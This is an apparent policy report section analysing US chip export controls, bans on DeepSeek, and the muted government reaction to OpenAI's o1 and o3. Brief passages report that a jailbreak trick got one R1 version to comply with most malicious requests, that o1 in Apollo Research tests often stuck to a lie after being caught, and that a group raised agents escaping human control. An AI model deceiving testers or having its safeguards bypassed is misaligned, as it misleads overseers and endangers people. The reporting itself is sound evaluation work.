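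Critics of the controls often claim both that DeepSeek got round them, through smuggling or rented computers abroad, and that a shortage of chips forced it to innovate. These claims conflict, because the more chips DeepSeek obtained secretly, the less scarcity can explain its efficiency. A large secret supply would still mean that the controls had failed, but through weak enforcement. Stricter enforcement might fix that, though it could make the problem worse if scarcity really did produce lasting advances.

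A more cautious version of the efficiency argument is easier to defend. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman that many countries want useful, affordable AI more than the largest possible model. By pushing Chinese developers to use less computing power, the United States might help them win those customers, even if American companies kept the best models.

### Did DeepSeek still need more chips?

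DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His statement is useful evidence that the controls were hindering DeepSeek because he was not arguing for them, although he might have hoped that complaining would help to end them.

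After R1's release, DeepSeek also stopped accepting new registrations and blamed cyberattacks. Goodrich thinks it more likely that the company didn't have enough chips to serve all its new users. Answering millions of questions, known as inference, takes a lot of computing power even if the model was cheap to train. Reasoning models need even more because they generate long chains of steps for each answer. CSIS likewise expected the computing demands of inference to stop Chinese companies from offering their services worldwide, though it wanted the United States to replace blanket restrictions with more targeted ones.

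Amodei saw the controls as a way to keep China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He argued that a smuggler might hide $1 billion worth of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion. On this view, R1 did not test the controls, because DeepSeek had made it with fewer chips than they were meant to block.

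It is reasonable to judge a policy by its larger aim, but if defenders treat each Chinese success only as a sign that the controls need more time, nothing could count against the policy. Amodei avoided this problem by giving dates and a quantity of chips. His case also assumes that a temporary lead would be very valuable, because he thought a country with such AI could use it to extend its lead. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept the drawbacks of the controls, especially if China can build a competitive chip industry in the meantime.

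### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The known smuggling cases were small by Amodei's standard. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That would be about 8,000 chips at the roughly $20,000 each implied by Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's stock. Prosecutors find only some smuggling, so the true total was certainly larger. US officials had suspected DeepSeek of holding unauthorised H100s, but its published accounts of V3 and R1 mention only H800s and, for preparatory experiments, A100s. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

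China's own chips did not quickly replace the American chips it could no longer buy. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed R1's successor after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but its report fits what Liang had said about his company's main problem. This evidence suggests that access to American chips still mattered.

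The US government also tested DeepSeek's models. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones. On software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best. One American model also matched DeepSeek's performance at an average cost 35 percent lower, which undercut the belief that DeepSeek had made AI uniquely cheap. But DeepSeek's models had spread despite their weaker performance, with downloads up nearly 1,000 percent since January.

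The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", and CAISI, an agency under him, had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But its next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, was less favorable to American AI. CAISI found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and the model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

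CAISI nevertheless placed V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, with capabilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored models on a single scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44 percent against 78 percent on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

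V4 looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and developers could not train on some of those tests. But any estimate in months depends on which abilities the tests measure and how much weight each gets.

Eight months is close to the gap Amodei saw in January 2025, when he judged V3 to be near the level of American models seven to ten months older. In February, Goodrich put the American lead at three to six months. The three estimates used different methods, so they cannot show a precise trend. Still, China had not caught up by spring 2026, though we might have expected it to if the controls no longer mattered. Its developers also had not fallen steadily further behind, contrary to what supporters of the controls had predicted.

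The gap is also an imperfect test of the controls, because American companies had more money and an earlier start, and Washington changed its chip policy after R1. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought far more of the chips Liang wanted, and the gap would probably have been smaller. The evidence suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but does not show that they produced the growing American lead Amodei hoped for.

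## What did governments do after DeepSeek?

After January 2025, many governments restricted DeepSeek's app, usually only on their own staff's devices. The US government also changed its rules on chip sales to China several times over the next two years. DeepSeek's R1 model probably caused only one of those changes, a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. The Trump administration agreed to allow H20 sales again three months later.

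### The first fortnight in Washington

On 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" (Mintz, 2025). He also welcomed it, seeing faster and cheaper ways of making AI as a good thing (Nolan, 2025). David Sacks, his adviser on AI, argued that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order (Meyer, 2025). But R1 cannot have been Trump's reason for revoking the order, because he did so on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before Nvidia's shares fell.

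Members of Congress and some technology companies called for tighter export controls, according to Mintz. Within days John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House select committee on China, asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill on 29 January. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), presented it as a response to DeepSeek. The bill would ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, American investment in Chinese AI, and companies' joint research with Chinese partners. Universities would face similar limits, according to PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Hawley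 had already proposed export controls and sanctions in his 2023 framework with Richard Blumenthal.

*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argued that the bill would hurt American technical leadership instead of protecting it. For instance, a ban on importing Chinese AI could have kept American researchers from studying R1. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and had gone no further by the end of August 2026.

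In early February, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed banning DeepSeek from federal devices. They feared the Chinese government could use the app for surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. Their bill, *H.R. 1121* (2025), lists 18 sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, but by then Congress had enacted part of the proposal through other legislation.

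Congress put two bans on DeepSeek's AI into the annual defence law, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The first gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, and barred contractors from using such AI in their defence work (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The second applies to intelligence agencies and covers only the DeepSeek application and its successors (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). Both allow exceptions for research and national security.

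The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1532 as also prohibiting AI from other Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean companies. The section's text is weaker and only requires the defence secretary to consider guidance on companies that pose a security risk.

Civilian agencies got a common rule later, though some had already acted on their own. The Defense Information Systems Agency blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, and the Commerce Department told staff in March not to use it, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. On 26 July 2026, the secretary of homeland security ordered all civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*, and published the order that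 October. China's foreign and commerce ministries accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

The device ban probably succeeded because it was easy to write and disrupted little. Congress had already banned TikTok from government devices, so legislators had a precedent to copy, and few officials depended on an app that had become popular only days earlier. Hawley's bill, by contrast, would have disrupted research and investment that many Americans valued.

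### Privacy orders and security bans

| Government | Action in early 2025 | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data (30 January) | Privacy |
| Taiwan | The government barred public bodies from using DeepSeek (31 January to 3 February) | Security |
| Australia | The government ordered federal bodies to remove it from their systems (4 February) | Security |
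| South Korea, ministries | Several blocked it on work computers (from 5 February) | Security |
| South Korea, privacy regulator | It had new downloads of the app suspended (15 February) | Privacy |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | Their governors banned it from state devices (31 January, 10 February and 11 February) | Security |

Italy's authority, the Garante, had also been the first to act against ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed its product in 2023 to return to Italy. The Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This left the Garante with much less to negotiate about than it had with OpenAI, and it issued its order soon afterwards.

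DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law and revised its privacy policy. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

A company can meet a privacy objection by changing what it collects, where it sends the data and what it tells users, but it can do much less about an objection to Chinese law. According to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security pointed out that DeepSeek's servers were in China, where the authorities have "extensive authority" to access private companies' systems. DeepSeek could not remove that risk by changing its privacy policy while it kept the data there.

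These arguments are strong for the app but much weaker for the model, because anyone can run a downloaded copy of R1 on their own computers without sending DeepSeek anything. The American rules for the Defense Department and civilian agencies still cover the models as well as the app, and the civilian order extends to other companies' products built with them. In the passage TechRadar quotes, the Department of Homeland Security warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but its example was a set of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. A government may reasonably avoid software it can't fully inspect, though that reason would also apply to many models from other countries.

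### The select committee's report

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, its case against the company, on 16 April 2025. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and altering answers to suit the Communist Party. It also said that DeepSeek had probably trained its models on American models' outputs without permission, a form of distillation, and that it had relied on chips the United States restricted.

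The evidence for these charges varied. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored data in China, and anyone could see the chatbot avoid questions about Tiananmen Square. The distillation charge relied heavily on what OpenAI, a competitor, had told the committee. The charge about chips relied on outside estimates of how many DeepSeek had, and it had bought some of them legally.

The committee recommended broadening export controls, improving enforcement, and preparing for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. It was concerned with who would have new models first, whereas Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had also wanted to minimise surprise, had focused mainly on what new models could do.

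### Six decisions on chips

| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule, which controls chip sales worldwide | Keep advanced chips and models out of rivals' hands |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell the H20 to China | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | It says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | The rule burdened companies and offended partner countries |
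| July 2025 | It promises to license H20 sales | Keep Chinese developers using American technology |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | Strengthen American technology companies |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres | Close a gap that let them rent chips they could not buy |

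The Biden administration announced the diffusion rule a week before R1 came out, so the rule was not a reaction to R1. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners faced few limits on buying chips, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

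The change of president best explains why the diffusion rule failed. Nvidia had attacked it publicly before Trump took office, and the new administration dropped it during a week when Trump was visiting Gulf states that wanted to buy large numbers of chips. Both supporters and opponents of the rule could cite R1 in their favor. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the Commerce Department formally withdrew the rule only 18 months later, with its new restrictions of 16 November 2026.

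DeepSeek helps explain why the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the performance limits set in October 2023, but its memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory is especially useful for running reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, so R1 made the chip more valuable just as it alarmed Congress. Representatives Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for the restriction in January because of DeepSeek. The tariffs that Washington and Beijing were rapidly raising on each other in April could also explain the timing. Officials had already considered restricting the H20 under Biden, so R1 may have sped up the decision rather than caused it.

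In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company said the government had promised to grant H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the chip as a bargaining tool. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Officials had said in April that they were restricting the chip because it might be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and a payment does not prevent that. Trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying explain the reversal better than any new evidence about DeepSeek.

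Trade talks and lobbying also came before the December decision. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce in October 2025, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Huang had lobbied for months. Huang met Trump shortly before Congress dropped the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* counts its removal among Huang's victories, which suggests he had influence but does not prove that the meeting caused the removal.

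The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions the Commerce Department attached to H200 sales to China in January 2026. These sales could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to pass checks. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country for onward shipment. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

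Nvidia had unusual access while officials were writing those conditions. Its lawyer Tim Teter told members of Congress that the Commerce Department had shared a draft with the company, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed them on to the government. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports his account from a House committee's summary and says it was not clear whether the government accepted any of the changes.

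### Where the H200 sales stand

By 11 May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.44 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine*. Tencent got permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military in January 2025. Alibaba wanted roughly 950,000 and got approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

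Few of the approved chips reached mainland China at first. In July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China began admitting limited numbers of them in August but required buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

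Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had left further sales out of its forecast. Financial Express repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If that number is right, the chips would be worth $12 billion at $20,000 each, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales. Beijing had become a bigger obstacle to sales than Washington, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

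The Commerce Department's November rule restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on.

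DeepSeek was not the immediate cause of the November rule. Officials had become divided over chip policy, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Congress was also angry about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that US authorities were investigating for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 1 December, Huang acknowledged to a congressional committee that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

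*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to put stricter controls into the next defence bill. One proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips much as it can block arms sales. Bessent, whose department had helped draft the November rule, said days later that no further restrictions were necessary (*Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

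### From safety to competition

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also concluded from Chinese progress that America needed leading open models "founded on American values", because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. The plan proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and left developers free to decide whether to publish their models' weights. Biden's order had told officials to study the risks of publishing weights, whereas the new plan treated open models mainly as a way to gain influence abroad.

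The plan also told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, which led to its evaluation of DeepSeek that September. The plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips and said that denying chips to adversaries was a matter of national security. The administration published the plan about a week after agreeing to let Nvidia sell H20s to China again.

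American companies still had reasons to use Chinese models in late 2026, and Airbnb was using Alibaba's in customer support. Two House committee chairmen, one of them Moolenaar, found that the United States lacked open models that could match Chinese ones on both price and performance. The chairmen wanted to extend the federal ban beyond DeepSeek to all Chinese models, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

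People thus cited R1 as a reason to regulate American companies less, to cut research ties with China, to tighten chip controls, to loosen them, and to give away more American models. We would expect this from Kingdon's account, since most of these people had wanted the same policy before January 2025. R1 was also unusually ambiguous. It was cheap, Chinese, open and made with American chips, so each camp could draw its lesson from a different fact.

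These proposals had little to do with the concerns of 2023. R1 was a powerful model that anyone could modify and that could not be recalled once released, which was close to what many AI safety researchers had warned about. CAISI later found that when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Neither Hawley's bill nor the device bans dealt with that problem outside government. The December 2025 defence law ordered the Pentagon to write a framework for testing AI models, including their security, but only for the Pentagon's own use.

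This change of subject began before R1. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and in 2023 senators had used competition with China to argue against a pause. Washington was also partly returning to the economic and geopolitical concerns that Schiff found in its earlier AI strategies. R1 made the argument about competition much easier to defend because politicians could point to a Chinese product that voters could download. Safety remained part of relations between the American and Chinese governments. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, a month before Washington published its order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

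## Why did o1 and o3 draw so little policy reaction?

A month before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI announced a considerably stronger reasoning model, o3, and governments hardly reacted. They had reacted only slightly more to its predecessor, o1, which OpenAI released as a preview on 12 September 2024 and in full on 5 December. R1 drew a bigger reaction than o3 despite being the weaker model, so a model's strength alone did not determine how strongly governments responded.

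### What the scores showed

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with results on several difficult tests.

| Test | Task | Earlier models | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle | 5% (GPT-4o) | 25–32% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| FrontierMath | Solve advanced problems written with mathematicians' help | About 2% | – | 25.2% |
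| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | 4.4% a year earlier | 48.9% | 71.7% |

The scores for o1 on ARC-AGI come from CSET, the FrontierMath scores from SiliconANGLE (2024), and the gap between o1 and o3 on the software test from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. Language models had taken four years to get from 0 to 5 percent on ARC-AGI. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created the test, called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as versatile as a person. It still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score under 30 percent on the next version of the test, where a smart person would score over 95 percent.

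There were other reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained the o3 that Chollet tested on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and the FrontierMath and software scores were the company's own. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one Chollet had tested.

All three tests still looked hard in December 2024, but later models have far exceeded these scores. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original ARC-AGI. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

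### How small was the reaction?

Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement, according to the journalist Lovely's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (2025). His companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, adds that the day after the announcement, readers could find headlines in the *New York Times*, *WIRED*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggesting that AI progress was slowing. Lovely did not count articles systematically, and Fortune and several technology sites covered o3 immediately, but R1 clearly received far more coverage.

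In *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?*, the American law professors Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) complained that Congress had mostly reacted to each breakthrough, and they urged it to take "immediate regulatory action". They wanted rules in place before models crossed dangerous thresholds, coordination between countries, and preparation for lost jobs. But they offered no draft bill and specified no threshold, so in Kingdon's terms they had a problem without a finished proposal. Their claim that AGI was now inevitable also went well beyond Chollet's reading of the same scores.

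Official bodies did pay some attention to the new models. The US and British AI safety institutes tested o1 before its full release and published their results on 18 December in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They compared it with GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute gave the models 40 public cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 45 percent, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, while the best older model solved 35 percent. On the British institute's software-engineering tasks, o1 scored 50 percent and the best older model scored 67 percent.

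The institutes concluded that, apart from cryptography, o1 was largely on par with older models. Their two publications give slightly different figures, but neither would have alarmed a minister. On British cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level, NIST's summary lists a score of 36 percent for o1 and 46 percent for the best older model, while the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists 46 percent for both.

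The tests probably understated what o1 could do. The institutes had limited time and an early version that struggled to use software tools. They also compared o1 with models that included o1-preview, another reasoning model, which could hide some of what the new method had added. US AISI and UK AISI warned that their results did not indicate whether o1 was safe to release.

Other evidence was less comforting. Frazier and colleagues pointed out that o1 had scored much higher than earlier models on questions about practical laboratory biology. Lovely reported that in tests by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates models for AI companies, o1 was far more likely to stick to a lie after the testers caught it. OpenAI (2024) acknowledged in its safety document on o1 that training models to reason could increase "potential risks that stem from heightened intelligence".

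The first full *International AI Safety Report*, which countries had agreed to support at Bletchley, came out on 29 January 2025, according to the UK government (2025). Its contributors had finished writing on 5 December, before o3 was announced, so the chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note at the front. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), he wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach, and that the trend could have "profound implications for AI risks". He also said there was no evidence yet of its real-world effects. This was an unusually prominent warning about a single model, but the report was not allowed to recommend policies, so no government had to respond. It also appeared two days after Nvidia's shares fell sharply, when officials were focused on another model.

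A US House of Representatives task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published its report on AI on 17 December, three days before OpenAI announced o3. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) counts 85 recommendations, on subjects from farming to federal preemption of state laws. The task force preferred a "flexible sectoral regulatory framework" and thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to act at once (Elkind, 2024, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*).

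The House task force reported just before o3, so it could not respond to that model, but o1-preview had been available for three months. The Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for a new federal AI agency, found the word "catastrophic" only once in the report's 273 pages, in a footnote (*How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety*). It also complained that the task force had not discussed advanced agents escaping human control (*CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report*). The group was promoting its own bill, but its complaint gives a fair idea of how little frontier models worried the House at the time.

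The Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule in mid-January 2025. CSET reports that the rule restricted transfers of closed models' weights if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure from the 2023 executive order. Officials kept a threshold based entirely on training compute, although o1 and o3 had just shown another way to make a model more capable.

### Six explanations

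| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Only specialists could see the gains | Specialists react to o1 and o3, but most voters and officials do not |
| The public could not use o3 | More reaction to o1, which people could use, and to o3 after its release |
| Journalists thought progress had stalled | Little coverage, and officials who feel no urgency |
| Holidays and a change of administration got in the way | A normal reaction to o1 in September, and a delayed one to o3 in early 2025 |
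| Opponents of safety rules were organised after SB 1047 | Officials notice the models, but proposals for new duties on developers fail or never appear |
| Existing institutions absorbed the news | Tests and briefings instead of new laws or summits |

The idea that only specialists could see the gains fits both models well. Lovely argued that few people do graduate-level science, so few would notice that a model had overtaken experts at it. A chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry" was much easier to notice. For the same reason, o3 was a poor focusing event by Birkland's definition, which requires policymakers and the public to learn of an event at almost the same time.

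Lack of access is a weaker explanation. OpenAI at first opened o3 only to safety researchers who applied, and it gave no firm release date (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). But paying customers had been able to use o1-preview since September, and governments ignored that too. No comparable burst of policy came when OpenAI released o3 the following April, although by then R1 had taken away much of the novelty.

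The belief that AI had "hit a wall" was strongest in November 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that making models larger no longer brought proportional gains, and reporters had heard of similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. o3 seemed to show that he could be right about larger models while progress continued by another route. The belief may well explain why some editors passed over o3, but not why o1-preview had a quiet reception two months before those reports. It is also hard to know how many officials shared the belief.

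The timing of o3 was certainly bad for drawing a policy reaction. Mondaq's *US House Report Addresses AI Concerns Including Privacy and Data Security* notes that the House task force published its report just before members left town until the new session. Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). The AI advisers Trump had named could not yet give orders, and their predecessors had a month left in office.

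Yet within four weeks of the o3 announcement, Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule and an order to speed up AI data centre construction. They could evidently still act on AI when they had a measure ready. The change of president probably affected the direction of policy more than its speed. Kudrin and colleagues doubted that even the task force's cautious report would shape legislation, because the incoming administration insisted on light regulation. The holidays cannot explain why o1 drew so little reaction in September, though the election campaign might.

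Organised opposition is a harder explanation to test. When o1-preview came out, advocates of frontier safety rules already had a finished bill, SB 1047, awaiting Governor Newsom's signature. He vetoed it but signed a narrower law a year later, so the opposition did not prevent every new duty on developers. It may have deterred legislators from proposing others, but there is very little evidence of why a bill was never drafted.

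The last explanation, more flattering to governments, is that keeping up with AI advances had become routine work. In spring 2023 neither Britain nor the United States had an institute to test GPT-4, and worried politicians responded by creating new bodies and calling a summit. By December 2024, there were staff whose job was to test o1 and update ministers on the science. In principle this is a welcome change, because a government that learns of advances routinely should not need a burst of alarm each time.

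But the institutes had no power to change a rule, and the officials who did kept the old threshold. The mild verdict on o1 may also have reassured officials more than the tests justified. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether institutions took the news into account or played it down. Bengio, at least, came to think his annual report was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which he wrote with two colleagues, introduced shorter updates between editions.

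### The comparison with R1

| | o1 and o3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Long chains of intermediate steps, trained with rewards | Much the same |
| Score on a US school mathematics competition | o1: 79.2%; o3: 96.7% | 79.8% |
| Access at first | o1: paid preview; o3: selected safety researchers | Free app and downloadable weights |
| Intermediate steps | Hidden | Visible |
| Country | United States | China |
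| Effect on investors | No comparable shock | Record one-day fall in Nvidia's market value |
| US administration | Outgoing | Took office on the day of release |

R1 was about as good as o1 and well behind o3, so its level of ability does not explain why governments reacted more strongly to it. R1's gains were also in the same specialised subjects, mainly mathematics and programming, so the obscurity of those gains cannot fully explain the muted reaction to o1 and o3. This suggests that officials and voters notice a technical advance when it comes with something they already understand. Almost anyone can understand a free Chinese app that rivals an expensive American one, or a record fall in a famous company's shares.

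The order of events suggests that a free Chinese model was not enough by itself to draw a policy reaction. V3 got little notice outside the field in December, and politicians in Washington spoke up about R1 only after the app became popular and Nvidia's shares crashed. Those two events came within days of each other, and V3 was released during the same holidays as o3, so we cannot say how much the app's popularity, the crash and the holiday timing each contributed.

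The comparison also can't separate the effect of R1's Chinese origin from the effect of investors' losses, because investors were alarmed partly by a Chinese newcomer catching up with restricted chips. Timing is also a plausible explanation, since by late January Congress was back at work and the new president had a reason to comment. To separate these causes, we would need something like a free American reasoning model that was released in an ordinary week and did not move share prices.

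R1 is also consistent with the "wall" explanation. People who believed the leaders had stalled might have expected a cheap rival to catch up, so they could have seen o3 as unimportant and R1 as confirmation.

The opposition to SB 1047 also fits the contrast. Legislators could target DeepSeek without imposing new duties on OpenAI, Google or Meta, and few American companies had reason to defend a Chinese app. But an administration that disliked AI regulation and wanted to beat China would have produced the same pattern without any lobbying.

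The US institute had tested o1 before its full release but did not publish its evaluation of R1 until September 2025. When the market reacted to R1 in January 2025, officials therefore had no test of their own to help them judge whether the reaction was proportionate. This gives some support to the idea that prior testing calms the response, though one case is very little evidence.

The most likely explanation is that o1 and o3 gave non-specialists nothing concrete to react to, and that o3 also came at a bad time. Restricted access and the story that AI had hit a "wall" probably made this worse. Opposition affected which policies were possible more than whether anyone noticed the models. Even after R1, the main measures dealt with Chinese data access and chips, so little policy addressed the technical advance that all three models shared.

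### Computation spent while answering

Governments had particular reason to notice this advance because it made training compute, a measure they had just begun to rely on, less useful. Training compute excludes inference compute, which a reasoning model uses to produce each answer.

On the ARC-AGI test, o3 scored 75.7 percent when it made six attempts at each puzzle. It scored 87.5 percent when it made 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation. Both results came from the same trained model, so a threshold based on training compute would not distinguish between them.

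Training a model to reason also changes how well it can perform for a given amount of training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, discusses the size of this effect in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. On certain science and mathematics tests, a non-reasoning model of similar scale would have needed ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model.

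R1 was well below both the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the American one of 10<sup>26</sup>. DeepSeek reports training V3, the model it turned into R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb (six operations for each active parameter and token), that took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and turning V3 into R1 added only a little. If the tenfold gain applied to R1, then on such tests it would match an ordinary model trained with about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the European threshold. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* makes the same general point about both thresholds.

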